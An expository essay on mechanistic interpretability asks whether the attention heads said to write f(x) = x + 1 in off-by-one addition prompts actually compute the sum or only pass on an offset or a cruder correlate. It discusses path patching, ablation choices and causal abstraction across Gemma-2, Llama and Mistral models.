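# Do the attention heads said to write f(x) = x + 1 compute it, or only a correlate of it?

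## Off-by-one addition and the heads said to write x + 1

Off-by-one addition is a toy task for language models. The prompt gives a few sums whose answers are all one too high, then a sum with its answer missing: "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". A model that follows the pattern continues with 7 instead of 6. Researchers call the completed sums in-context examples, or shots. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from such examples without further training. The task interests researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. It probably never appeared in the model's training data, so the parts that add the one must get it from the examples.

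*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) traced the extra +1 in one model, Google's Gemma-2 with 9 billion parameters, to a handful of components called attention heads. According to the paper, these heads write out the function f(x) = x + 1. This could mean that the heads add one to the true sum themselves. They might instead pass on something like an instruction to add one, which later parts of the model carry out, or they might write something cruder that happens to pick out the right digit on the experiment's prompts. Below, x is the true sum in the test question (6 for "3+3="), k is the offset in the examples (+1 here), and x + k is the answer that fits the examples (7).

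### From prompt to digit

Gemma-2 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It splits the prompt into tokens (each digit is one token) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream, at each token's position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that this vector starts as a code for the token itself and that each layer then adds to it. Two kinds of component in each layer add to the vector.

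An attention head moves information between positions. At position i it gives every position j, up to and including i, a weight a_ij, and the weights sum to 1. It then adds this vector to the stream at i:

Σ_j a_ij · h_j · W_V · W_O

Here h_j is the stream at position j on entry to the layer, and W_V and W_O are learned matrices. The product h_j · W_V is the head's "value" at j. Two other learned matrices turn the stream at i into a "query" and the stream at j into a "key", and the attention weights depend on how well the two match. Where a head attends is therefore separate from what it writes. A head at the final "=" of the running prompt may put nearly all its weight on the "3" and the "5", but by that layer the stream at those positions can hold much more than the digit's identity, and W_V and W_O determine which part of it goes into the output.

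An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream at that position by a learned matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back. An MLP layer at the final "=" therefore cannot fetch anything from "1+1=3", but it can combine what the heads have already brought there, such as a 6 and some sign that the answers are one too high.

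After the last layer one more matrix, the unembedding W_U, converts the stream at the final position into logits: one score for each token the model could produce next, which a further function (softmax) turns into probabilities. The stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the logits are a sum too:

logits = Σ (each head's output · W_U) + Σ (each MLP layer's output · W_U) + (starting vector · W_U)

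This lets us measure how much a single head adds directly to the logit of "7". But the head's vector also stays in the stream, where later heads and MLP layers read it, and part of its effect on "7" may reach the logits only through them. Much of whether the +1 heads compute x + 1 or only a correlate of it depends on this indirect effect.

### How often models answer x + 1

A single example can be enough for a model to start adding one to sums. In their conference slides for *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Ren and Jia (2026) show Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters continuing "1+1=3, 2+2=" with 5. They also tested six openly available models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3, Google's Gemma-2, Microsoft's Phi-4, Mistral-v0.1 and Qwen-2.5) on 100 questions using numbers between 0 and 999, with up to 32 examples per question. In all six, accuracy rose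 with the number of examples, while the share of ordinary answers (6 for "3+3=") fell. Llama-3 and Phi-4 were close to perfect with eight examples.

The other models did worse. On single-digit sums, Gemma-2 gave x + 1 in 33% of cases with four examples and in 86% with sixteen. Llama-2, the oldest of the models whose heads the team later traced, did so in only 6% of single-digit cases, so "all models can do it" overstates the results. Models also sometimes produce a number that is neither x nor x + 1. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5, which split long numbers into digits, got worse as the numbers grew.

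With 32 examples, Gemma-2 and Llama-3 both became less accurate as the offset k moved away from zero towards 10 or −10, though Gemma-2 recovered at exactly ±10, perhaps because adding ten doesn't change the last digit. Gemma-2 was also more accurate with even offsets than with odd ones, which a mechanism that simply counted up k steps would not obviously explain.

Copying could account for some of these correct answers. If "4+2=7" is among the examples, a model can answer "3+3=" with 7 by repeating it. The main measurement rules this out by keeping the test answer out of the examples. In a separate comparison, Mistral and Gemma-2 scored higher when the answer did appear among them. Ye and colleagues take this as a hint that these two models rely more on copying than on inducing a function, but say a firm conclusion would need more analysis. The hint complicates their study of attention heads,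 which uses Gemma-2 and single-digit problems, where the small number of possible answers makes repeats more likely.

A model can also answer off-by-one prompts correctly without anything like a +1 rule. In a side experiment, the team trained a small three-layer transformer from scratch on an even mix of ordinary sums and off-by-two sums, with no off-by-one sums. Averaged over five runs, it answered off-by-one prompts correctly 75.7% of the time, compared with 16.0% for ordinary sums and 10.6% for off-by-two sums. It seems to have learned to answer midway between its two training tasks. A model this small is weak evidence about Gemma-2.

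### Path patching

Accuracy figures cannot show where in the model the one gets added. For that the team used path patching, a method they took from Wang and colleagues (2023). It works on pairs of prompts. The base prompt has correct examples ("1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=") and the contrast prompt has the raised ones ("1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3="). The test question is the same in both. Then:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store what every component outputs.
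2. Run the contrast prompt again, but give one head, the sender, the output it had on the base prompt. Let the change travel to a chosen target, which may be the logits or the input to a later head.
3. Put the target's altered state into the contrast run, and read off the logits of 6 and 7.

If the model now leans back towards 6, the sender was carrying part of the +1 along that route.

To put a number on "leans back", let F be the logit of the ordinary answer minus the logit of the raised answer, here the logit of 6 minus the logit of 7. The relative logit difference is

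r = [F(patched contrast run) − F(contrast run)] / [F(contrast run) − F(base run)]

An r of 0 means the patch changed nothing. An r of −100% means it undid the whole effect of the raised examples. For a sense of scale, Ye and colleagues report F = 7.17 on the base prompt and F = −1.26 on the contrast prompt in a later evaluation, so the denominator is −8.43. With those values a head with r = −27% would raise F by about 2.3, from −1.26 to roughly 1.0, which is enough to put 6 back in front of 7. (The −27% that they found for one head comes from prompts with fewer examples, so this shows the size of the unit and not that head's actual logits.)

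The measure has two limitations, which are deductions from the formula and the set-up, not findings in the paper. First, F is a difference between two logits, so a head that only lowers the logit for 6 can score as well as one that raises the logit for 7, and a head that raises the logits for 7, 8 and 9 together scores the same as one that raises only the logit for 7. Second, x does not change within each pair of prompts, so path patching detects heads whose output changes with k but does not show whether that output also changes with x. A component that only computed 3+3 would produce much the same vector on both prompts, so path patching would barely detect it.

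### The heads in Gemma-2

Gemma-2 9B has 672 heads, 16 in each of its 42 layers. H39.7 is head 7 in layer 39, counting from zero. To save computing power, the team ran the search on 100 single-digit prompts with four examples each and kept the sixteen-example prompts for testing the result. With four examples, the model gives x + 1 only a third of the time, so the behaviour was still weak during the search. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because r registers a shift between 6 and 7 even when 6 stays ahead.

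With the logits as the target, ten heads passed the team's threshold of |r| > 2%. H39.7 had an r of −27%. The ten heads differ in where they attend.

Six of them (H39.7, H39.12, H36.7, H32.1, H32.6 and H25.13) attend from the final "=" to the answers in the examples, the "3" and the "5" of the running prompt. These are the function induction (FI) heads. Ye and colleagues give them the central role of carrying the +1 function from the examples to the test question and writing it there. Three more heads, H32.4, H28.6 and H24.9, fell between 1% and 2%, and the team includes them in some later experiments.

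The remaining four heads (H41.4, H41.5, H40.11 and H40.12) are in the last two layers. They attend mainly to the current token and to the marker that starts every prompt, where many researchers think heads direct attention they have no use for. When the team targeted the values of these four heads, it identified the FI heads as senders. The FI heads thus affect the logits both directly and through the last two layers. The team calls the four heads consolidation heads and suggests that they compare 6 with 7 and determine the output.

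The next step was to find which heads feed the FI heads. Patching with the value of H39.7 as the target identified three heads, and repeating this for the other FI heads brought the total to eight, in layers 29 to 38. These are called previous token (PT) heads because, at each example answer, they attend to the "=" just before it. Further rounds of patching found no more heads with a sizeable effect.

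Ye and colleagues combine these pieces into an account that both the paper and the slides label a hypothesis. At the "=" of "1+1=", early layers have already produced a provisional 2, but the next token is 3. PT heads, which attend from the 3 back to the "=", register the mismatch at the position of the 3. At the final "=", where early layers have produced a provisional 6, FI heads pick up the record of the mismatch and write out the +1 function, and consolidation heads then finalize the answer. The slides describe these roles more plainly: "Something is weird" for the PT heads, "Apply f(x)=x+1" to 6 for the FI heads, and "Weighing 6 and 7" for the consolidation heads. The paper thus has the FI heads write out a function, while the slides have them apply it to 6, which is a different operation.

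The logit lens, which converts the stream at an intermediate layer into logits as if it were the last, provides some independent support. On sixteen-example prompts, the curves for base and contrast examples nearly coincide until about layer 25 and then diverge. On the contrast prompts, the lead of 6 over 7 drops sharply after layer 38, where H39.7 and H39.12 write. This fits a model that adds first and adjusts late, but it does not show what form the adjustment takes.

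One FI head, H25.13, does not fit this account. It is in layer 25, but the earliest PT head on the list is in layer 29. Information in a transformer only moves from earlier layers to later ones, so H25.13 cannot use the output of the listed PT heads. Either it has another source, such as heads too weak to pass the threshold, or it does something different from the other FI heads.

The circuit as a whole is also incomplete. When the team knocked out the heads outside it, F on the contrast prompts was 0.56. The full model's F is −1.26 on those prompts and 7.17 on the base prompts, so the circuit alone covers 78.4% of the distance between those two values, which Ye and colleagues report as its faithfulness. But the circuit's F is still positive, which means it ranks 6 above 7. Adding six heads found by a further search raised faithfulness to 89%, though two of the six matched none of the roles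 in the proposed mechanism.

### Induction heads that copy a token

The name "function induction" comes from induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated sequences, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the logit of B ([A][B] … [A] → [B]). This takes two heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, records at B's position that the token before it was A. The second, the induction head, attends from the new A to the position with this record and copies B. If a text contains "Llama 0" and then "Llama" again, the pair raises the logit of "0". The rule holds for any A and B, and Olsson and colleagues identify such heads on repeated strings of random tokens, where only the repetition can help predict the next token.

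At the final "=" of the addition prompt, an ordinary induction head would attend to the tokens that followed earlier "=" signs, "3" and "5", and raise their logits. FI heads attend to the same positions, but their output must differ, because the answer, 7, appears nowhere in the prompt. Ye and colleagues describe ordinary induction as inducing a constant function, whose output is B regardless of the input, and their own mechanism as inducing a linear function, x + 1. The attention pattern cannot show which of the two functions a head contributes to.

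The family resemblance to induction heads is doubtful evidence anyway. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning in large models, but they rated their evidence for large models as correlational. Later work has weakened the idea. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model but excluded tokens that an induction head could have predicted from the training loss, so training did little to reward copying. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of a normally trained counterpart. Yet both models learned tasks whose answers are not in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital, at about the same point in training. When the target answer was absent from the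 examples, the altered model did better on 26 of the 28 tasks that showed a significant difference.

Off-by-one addition is a task of that kind when the answer doesn't appear in the examples. So the two-step layout of PT heads and FI heads is a fair reason to form the hypothesis, as Ye and colleagues did, but it is weak evidence that the FI heads work like induction heads or developed from them.

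### Llama-3, Mistral and Llama-2

The team repeated the path patching in three of the other five models, again with four examples per prompt. All three types of head appeared again, though not equally clearly.

| Model | Layers | FI heads | PT heads | Consolidation heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 42 | 6 (layers 25–39) | 8 (layers 29–38) | 4 (layers 40–41) |
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 3 (layers 23–26) | 5 (layers 21–24) | 7 (layers 28–31) |
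| Mistral-v0.1 7B | 32 | 7 (layers 30–31) | 3 (layer 29) | 2, weak (layer 31) |
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | 6 (layers 29–31) | 7 (layers 27–30) | 3 (layers 30–31) |

The evidence for FI and PT heads is stronger than the evidence for consolidation heads. Mistral's two consolidation heads have weaker effects and also attend to tokens other than their own. In Llama-2, one PT head attends to the "=" of a neighbouring example instead of the one right before the answer, and H30.3 is listed as both an FI head and a consolidation head. Another Llama-2 head, H16.24, passes the threshold at 2.12% but fits none of the roles, and Ye and colleagues treat it as noise. Llama-3 is the most useful replication because it performs the task well and the search there used numbers up to 999, so the heads cannot be specific to single digits.

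The depth of the FI heads affects which later layers could do the addition. Llama-3's last FI head is in layer 26, which leaves five full layers above it. In Gemma-2, the strongest evidence concerns layer 39, which leaves two full layers and one MLP layer. In Mistral and Llama-2, some FI heads are in the very last layer, with only a single MLP layer between them and the logits. If those heads only signal that 1 should be added, that MLP layer must do the addition alone.

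Ye and colleagues write that the FI heads may put the +1 function into the residual stream while later attention and MLP layers execute it. In their main experiments, removing the six FI heads makes Gemma-2 return to ordinary sums, and adding the output of all nine to an unrelated prompt shifts the digit logits towards x + 1. An early round of patching also showed that MLP layers matter at certain positions, but they left the MLP layers to future work. They also did not study the heads' own weights, either the query-key matrices that decide where an FI head attends or the matrices W_V and W_O that decide what it writes once it attends to the "3" and the "5".

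## Three readings of the claim and what each predicts

Ye and colleagues write that the FI heads write out the +1 function, and at least three mechanisms would fit that description. To distinguish them, let h be the vector that a head, or a group of heads, adds to the residual stream at the final "=". For single-digit answers, the relevant part of its direct effect on the logits, h · W_U, is ten numbers, one per digit.

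Under the computation reading, the heads' output h depends on the correct sum x, and its direct effect is largest for x + k, where k is the offset in the examples. On "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", the heads should raise 7 more than any other digit. If the question changes to "4+1=", they should raise 6 instead. If the question stays at "3+3=" but the example answers are two too high, they should raise 8. For this to work, x must reach h either from the residual stream at the final "=" or through the attention weights. Later layers only need to preserve the result.

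Under the instruction reading, h depends on k and hardly at all on x. The prompts "3+3=" and "4+1=" then get nearly the same vector, which amounts to "add one", and a later layer combines it with the 6 or the 5 already in the residual stream. The direct effect of such a vector need not favour any digit.

Under the correlate reading, h is something simpler that leads to x + 1 only in the conditions tested. Suppose that without the heads the digits 5, 6, 7 and 8 have logits of −1, 0, −1 and −4, so 6 has the highest. One head lowers 6 by 2, and another raises every digit above 6 by 1. The logits are now −1, −2, 0 and −3, so 7 has the highest, although neither head raised 7 alone. If 8 had started ahead of 7, the same two heads would have produced 8.

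On this reading, the two heads write a correlate of x + 1 rather than x + 1 itself, but they still cause the model to answer 7. Removing them would change the answer back to 6.

### Why two options are not enough

A third possibility is that the heads pass an instruction containing k, the number to add, to a later layer that does the adding. The heads would then still cause the +1, and their effect could still carry over to new sums. A researcher who considered only whether the heads compute x + 1 or correlate with it might take those two results as evidence that the heads do the adding.

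Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, found a clean example in a simpler task. They gave Llama-3-8B-instruct prompts containing pairs such as "5→8, 1→4" followed by a new input, "2→", to which the model has to add the same number k (here 3). The inputs run from 1 to 100 and k from 1 to 30. They averaged the output of three heads in layers 13 and 15 (of 32) over 100 prompts with the same k, using every integer from 1 to 100 once as the test input, so the average can't contain any particular x. They then took the output of thirty other heads, averaged over all values of k to remove information about k, and added both averages to the model's activations about a third of the way through the network, on prompts without examples.

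The model then gave x + k in 79% of cases, compared with 87% when it saw five real examples. The three heads supplied k, and later layers must have added it to x. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, which studies other few-shot tasks, similarly describes such a vector as roughly a sum of small "task signals", one from each example, with more weight on the clearer examples.

This doesn't settle what the FI heads do. The heads that Hu and colleagues studied have more than half the network above them, whereas H39.7 in Gemma-2 is close to the top. They speculate that heads in late layers mostly help format the output, because they come too late to interact much with the input. If that were true in general, it would be evidence against late heads carrying instructions, but it is a guess about one task in one model.

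### The heads need not all be alike

Ye and colleagues describe the +1 function as the sum of distinct contributions from different heads. When they added the output of one FI head at a time to short prompts such as "2=2, 3=", H39.7 raised x + 1, H32.1 raised digits above x in general, H24.9 lowered x and H28.6 lowered x − 1. They repeated this using head outputs from prompts with offsets of −2, −1 and 2. The effects of H39.7, H39.12 and H25.13 changed with the offset, but H32.1 and H24.9 lowered x every time.

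H24.9 therefore looks like a "not x" head, which is a correlate. H39.7 could fit either the computation reading or the instruction reading. It also matters whether a claim is about one head or the group's total effect, since the group might fit a reading that no single head does if the imprecise effects of a few heads add up to a peak at x + 1.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) also found that heads divide the work in ordinary addition. They sorted the influential heads of GPT-J, an older open model, by what best described their output on sums a + b, and found that some carried a, some b, some a + b and some a mixture. Restoring 20 of the model's 448 heads achieved more than 80% of the effect of restoring all of them. The a + b heads relied mostly on earlier MLP layers, which suggests that they moved a sum computed elsewhere. Likewise, if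 an FI head's output favours x + k, the head may have done the addition or only collected the result.

The correlate reading also has precedent. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition (2025)* splits the attention of Llama-3.1-8B into simpler units and identifies a family of them that activates on prompts such as "36 + 62 =". Each unit fetches certain operands using several unrelated heuristics, much as an earlier study found for single neurons. If models do ordinary sums with many such heuristics, it would not be surprising if they did the extra +1 that way too.

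### When activity counts as a representation

Philosophers of cognitive science have long argued about when a state inside a system represents something and when it merely goes along with it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adapted this debate to language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, summarise her test as three criteria. Activity R represents a property P in a task if

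- R carries information about P,
- the system uses this information to perform the task,
- R can misrepresent P.

Their example is a small circuit that compares two pairs of pictures and outputs whether both pairs match or both differ. One intermediate variable tracks whether the two faces in the second pair have the same expression, and the output depends on it. If an experimenter sets this variable to "different" while both faces are smiling, the circuit gives the wrong answer one would expect from that mistake.

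*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability (2025)* makes the first criterion more precise by requiring the activity to share enough mutual information with the property for a researcher to train a successful probe. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the property from the activity. The paper treats use as causal, so a representation must be one of the causes of the model's behaviour.

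The three heads in Hu and colleagues' study do well on all three criteria if P is the offset k. Six directions in each head's output capture 97% of its variation with k. When Hu and colleagues replaced the heads' output with an average over all k, accuracy on five-example prompts fell from 87% to 43%. Doing the same to random trios of other important heads made almost no difference. As for error, they found that in a prompt with conflicting examples, each example contributed a signal for its own offset, even when that offset was wrong for the others. A misprinted example would therefore lead the heads to carry the wrong k.

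The readings disagree about what P is for the FI heads. It could be the answer x + k, the offset k, or something like "x is wrong here". Measuring the information in the heads' output does little to distinguish these. When k is 1 in every prompt, x and x + 1 carry exactly the same information, because each determines the other. If x is 6 and a probe finds 7 in the heads' output, that is equally good evidence that the output contains 6.

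The use criterion is stricter because it depends on how the rest of the model uses the vector, whether as a 7, as "one more" or as "not 6". *Use and usability (2026)*, which compares concepts of representation across several disciplines, similarly argues that information an observer could decode from one brain area has no role in producing or explaining behaviour if it never reaches other parts of the system.

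The third criterion is contested. *Representation in large language models (2025)* accepts versions of the first two but leaves out misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing and so don't belong in a test for representation. Either way, errors are useful in practice. If the heads' output from one question is used in another, the specific wrong answer that results is evidence of what the output represents.

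### Computing under a description

Whether something computes x + 1 also depends on how one describes it. Geiger and colleagues try to pin this down with causal abstraction, which compares a network L with a candidate algorithm H. One map, τ, translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and another, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the map covers,

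τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

The network and the algorithm must agree under interventions as well as on ordinary inputs. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm with it.

The three readings can be written as small algorithms of this kind (the application to FI heads is an illustration and does not come from Geiger and colleagues). Let H now stand for the variable that the heads are supposed to carry:

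- Computation: H = x + k, and the answer is H.
- Instruction: H = k, and the answer is x + H.
- Correlate: H = 1 if the examples are off and 0 otherwise, and when H = 1 the model gives every larger digit a bit of extra score before picking the highest.

All three algorithms can answer 7 to the running prompt, but they respond differently when someone sets H by hand. Under the first, setting H to 9 gives 9 whatever the question. Under the second, setting H to 2 turns the 6 into an 8. Under the third, the answer depends on how far ahead of the other digits 6 was beforehand.

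This whole approach faces an old objection from Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that almost any object implements almost any computation if we are free enough in how we map physical states to computational ones. Causal requirements were meant to prevent this, but a theorem by Sutter and colleagues (2025), discussed by Geiger and colleagues, revives the problem for neural networks. Suppose a network solves a task, is large enough and has roughly invertible layers. Then for any algorithm that solves the task, some mapping makes the network an implementation of it. With no limits on the mapping, "the heads compute x + 1" and "the heads pass on k" could both be true, and there would be nothing left to settle between them.

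Geiger and colleagues accept this for a minimal sense of "implement". They reply that an explanation should also help us predict how the system will behave in untested cases, and that a contrived mapping gives little reason to expect that it will. They note that Sutter's team had great trouble finding the mappings, even though it knew they existed. For the picture-matching task, by contrast, a simple rotation of the activations was enough to reveal the algorithm in a trained network. They also cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task. They don't claim that linear maps are always right, and they mention small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way.

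This reply seems good enough for the FI heads, as long as researchers settle on the description before they run the test. The unembedding is a natural choice for decoding h because the model applies it to the final residual stream. A reading should then have to predict results for sums and offsets that weren't used to find the heads.

Whether a component computes x + 1 still depends on where we draw its boundary, but that doesn't affect the disagreement. Under all three readings, the FI heads and everything after them together produce x + 1, because the model does. The readings differ on how much of the computation is complete once the heads have written their output.

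### Correct answers cannot decide

A push that has nothing to do with x can produce x + 1 for every x. The following calculation is an illustration that nobody has fitted to Gemma-2. Suppose that the earlier layers have worked out x and give each possible answer y a score that peaks at x and falls off on both sides:

s(y) = −c(y − x)²

The constant c sets how sharp the peak is. Adding t·y gives a constant preference for larger digits. Moving from x to x + 1 lowers the first term by c and raises the second by t, so x + 1 scores higher than x if t is greater than c. Moving from x + 1 to x + 2 lowers the first term by another 3c and again raises the second by t, so x + 1 scores higher than x + 2 if t is less than 3c. Therefore, x + 1 has the highest score whenever t lies between c and 3c.

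Take x = 3 and t = 2, first with c = 1 and then with the flatter peak that c = 0.5 gives:

| Digit y | Total score, c = 1 | Total score, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| 4 | −1 + 8 = **7** | −0.5 + 8 = 7.5 |
| 5 | −4 + 10 = 6 | −2 + 10 = **8** |
| 6 | −9 + 12 = 3 | −4.5 + 12 = 7.5 |

The same push gives 4, which is x + 1, with the sharper peak and 5, which is x + 2, with the flatter one. With c = 1, the push would give the right off-by-one answer to every question whose answer is a single digit, so we could not tell from perfect accuracy on new sums whether the push contains x.

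Looking at all the probabilities instead of just the top answer doesn't help either. If t = 2kc, the total score can be rearranged as

−c(y − x)² + 2kc·y = −c(y − (x + k))² + a term without y

Softmax ignores a term that is the same for every digit, so the probabilities are identical to those of a model whose peak had actually moved from x to x + k. The formula also shows that a push can produce other offsets if its strength grows in proportion to k. Such a push carries information about k and starts to resemble an instruction, but no later layer has to read it. The "addition" happens when the two sets of scores are added together, and it goes wrong when the peak changes shape.

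Ye and colleagues found that the combined effect of Llama-2's FI heads leans towards x + 2 when the examples show +1, and they suggest that the heads may not be fully formed. A blunt push against a flatter peak might also explain this, though the calculation shows only that this is possible.

### A fixed vector cannot follow x

The constant preference gives a different answer for each x, but it always makes the same change to the logits. This is useful because researchers can measure changes in logits directly. The argument below follows from the structure of a transformer and is not a published result about FI heads.

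Let z be the residual stream at the final position just before the unembedding, and suppose we add the same vector v to it for every question. Ignoring normalisation, the logits go from z·W_U to (z + v)·W_U, so they change by v·W_U, which does not depend on x. If v raises the logit of 7 by 1.3 on "3+3=", it also raises it by 1.3 on "1+1=". In a grid of logit changes with a row for each x and a column for each digit, a fixed vector therefore produces vertical stripes, while a head that raises the logit of x + 1 produces a diagonal.

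Normalisation makes this slightly less tidy. Before the unembedding, the model divides the stream by a measure of its size. Call this size r without v and r′ with it, and let W_U absorb the learned scaling that goes with normalisation. The change in the logits is then

v·W_U / r′ + (r/r′ − 1) · (old logits)

The first term has the same pattern in every row, though its strength can vary between rows. The second term rescales the old logits. If adding v makes the stream larger, the old logits shrink, and so does the lead of x over the other digits. Normalisation alone could therefore make a fixed vector look like a weak "not x" head. But if the old logits treated x + 1 and x − 1 alike, shrinking them cannot favour x + 1 over x − 1, so it would not produce a clear diagonal at x + 1.

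A diagonal can therefore appear only if the heads' output varies with x, or if layers between the heads and the logits process that output in a way that depends on x. Hu and colleagues' averaged vectors were the same for every x, so they must belong to the second case.

### Predictions for four kinds of test

Researchers can test the readings in four main ways. Ablation removes the heads' contribution. Insertion adds their output to a prompt that has no offset. Swapping replaces their output on one prompt with their output on another. Probing trains a classifier to read x, k or x + k from the output. In the table, the heads' output comes from a prompt with sum x₁ and offset k₁. Insertion adds it to a prompt with sum x₂, and swapping puts it into a prompt with sum x₂ and offset k₂. The correlate column covers two simple cases: a push towards larger digits and a "not x" signal.

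The predictions follow from the definitions and calculations above, not from a published list. They assume that all the heads in the group behave alike, so a mixed group would give mixed results. In a swap, a push whose strength grows with k can look like an instruction. Holding the later layers fixed, so that they cannot respond to the new output, distinguishes the two, because only the push would keep its effect.

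| Test | Computation | Instruction | Correlate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The answer returns to x | The answer returns to x | The answer returns to x |
| Insertion | Raises x₁ + k₁, whatever x₂ is | Raises x₂ + k₁, through later layers | Larger digits: nearly the same change for every x₂. "Not x": lowers x₁ |
| Swapping | The answer moves to x₁ + k₁, even with later layers held fixed | The answer moves to x₂ + k₁, but not with later layers held fixed | Larger digits: x₂ plus a step that depends on the sharpness of the peak. "Not x": lowers x₁, so x₂ regains ground |
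| Probing, with x and k varied independently | x + k is readable, including for combinations of x and k left out of training | k is readable, x hardly | Larger digits: the strength of the push, but not x. "Not x": x, but not k |

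## Ablation: what removing the heads shows

Ablating a head means running the model without that head's contribution and checking whether the answer changes. If the +1 depends on the FI heads, a model without them should go back to ordinary sums. Gemma-2 does, which is good evidence that Ye and colleagues found the right heads, but much weaker evidence about what those heads write.

### What takes the head's place

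Later layers read the sum of everything below them, so a researcher who removes a head has to choose some other vector to stand in for its output. There are three common choices:

| Ablation | What replaces the head's output | What the replacement still contains |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Nothing, not even what the head adds on every prompt |
| Mean | The head's average output over many prompts | Whatever those prompts have in common |
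| Prompt-matched | The head's output on a partner prompt | Everything the two prompts share, plus whatever is specific to the partner |

Ye and colleagues mostly used matched replacement, to isolate the +1 in each prompt. For example, they replaced a head's output on "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=" with its output on "1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=". For mean ablation, they averaged each head's output at the final "=" over 100 ordinary addition prompts.

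As Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, mean ablation removes only the part of a head's output that varies between prompts. Zero ablation also removes the constant part, but zero is an arbitrary value, and the later layers may never have received such an input in training.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the head carried. Spoofing is the harm from misleading information in the replacement, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or leave it with contradictory signals. To estimate how much of the damage comes from spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement vector that does the least harm. This constant deletes as much information as zeros do, so any extra harm from zeros must come from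 spoofing.

The comparison used GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller model, on a task about names. In a typical prompt, Mary and John visit a store, Mary hands over an apple, and the model has to name John as the recipient. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 33.0% as much as the mean, and 88.9% as much as a matched replacement that swapped in random other names. Matched replacement therefore did the least damage of the usual methods, but its partner prompts were neutral about the answer. An ordinary addition prompt isn't neutral, because its examples show an offset of 0.

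### Six heads in Gemma-2, and the other models

Given sixteen examples, Gemma-2 answers x + 1 on 86% of the single-digit test prompts. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of the six FI heads with matched ones, the share of x + 1 answers fell to 0% and the share of ordinary sums rose to 100%. Replacing six random heads changed little. Zero and mean ablation of the FI heads gave the same percentages as the matched replacement.

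The team also removed the eight PT heads, whose output feeds into the FI heads. The model again returned almost completely to ordinary sums, whether the examples were off by one or by two.

Llama-3, Mistral and Llama-2 also switched back to ordinary sums when the team replaced their FI heads. The Llama-3 result is the most convincing, since the model has only three FI heads and the test used numbers up to 999. The Llama-2 result adds little, because the model gave x + 1 on only 6% of single-digit sums before the replacement, so there was hardly any off-by-one behaviour to remove.

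Removing six random heads is a weak control, because most of Gemma-2's 672 heads probably have nothing to do with this task. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, show how such a control can mislead. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output carries a description of the task, in 12 language models. Removing induction heads hurt accuracy on few-shot tasks more than removing random heads did. But some induction heads also scored highly as function vector heads. When they left the top 2% of function vector heads in place, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random ones, at least in models with more than a billion parameters.

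A comparable check for the FI heads would remove late heads that also attend to the example answers but fell below the path-patching threshold. Ye and colleagues don't report one. The drop from 86% to 0% is so large that the result would probably hold, but the check would show whether the drop is specific to these six heads or whether removing any six late heads with this attention pattern would cause it.

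### A replacement that pushes towards 6

Matched replacement has a more serious problem. Ye and colleagues also took the FI heads' outputs from ordinary addition prompts and added them to short prompts such as "2=2, 3=". Together the outputs raised x and lowered x − 1. Most of the heads had a clear effect, though one, H39.12, did almost nothing. The team suggests that in ordinary addition the heads may sharpen or double-check the answer. If so, matched replacement replaces a push towards 7 with a push towards 6.

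A simple calculation (an illustration, not from the paper) shows why this matters. Suppose that with the six heads at zero, the rest of the model leaves 6 ahead of 7 by L. With raised examples the heads reduce this lead by p, and with correct examples they increase it by q. If later layers don't react to the change, the lead of 6 over 7 on the off-by-one prompt is

- L − p with the heads intact,
- L with the heads at zero,
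- L + q with matched replacement.

The matched result shows only that L + q is positive. If q were large, L could be negative, and the model would have answered 7 even without the six heads. In that case, what the team put in would have caused the return to ordinary sums, rather than the removal of the heads.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), uses a scale on which +1 is a component's normal output on a prompt, −1 is its output on the partner prompt, and 0 is the midpoint, where the difference between the two prompts is gone. Matched replacement moves the output from +1 to −1, which fully reverses the signal. Removing the signal would take only half that change. Mean ablation moves each prompt to a different point, as far out as 5.1 for some prompts in their data. A midpoint replacement would be easy to run on the FI heads, but Ye and colleagues don't report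 one.

The paper also reports zero ablation, which removes most of this worry because zeros contain no push towards 6. The model still gave the ordinary sum every time, so L must be positive on these prompts. Mean ablation is less helpful. Averaging over different questions blurs any push towards a particular x, but all the prompts in the average have an offset of 0.

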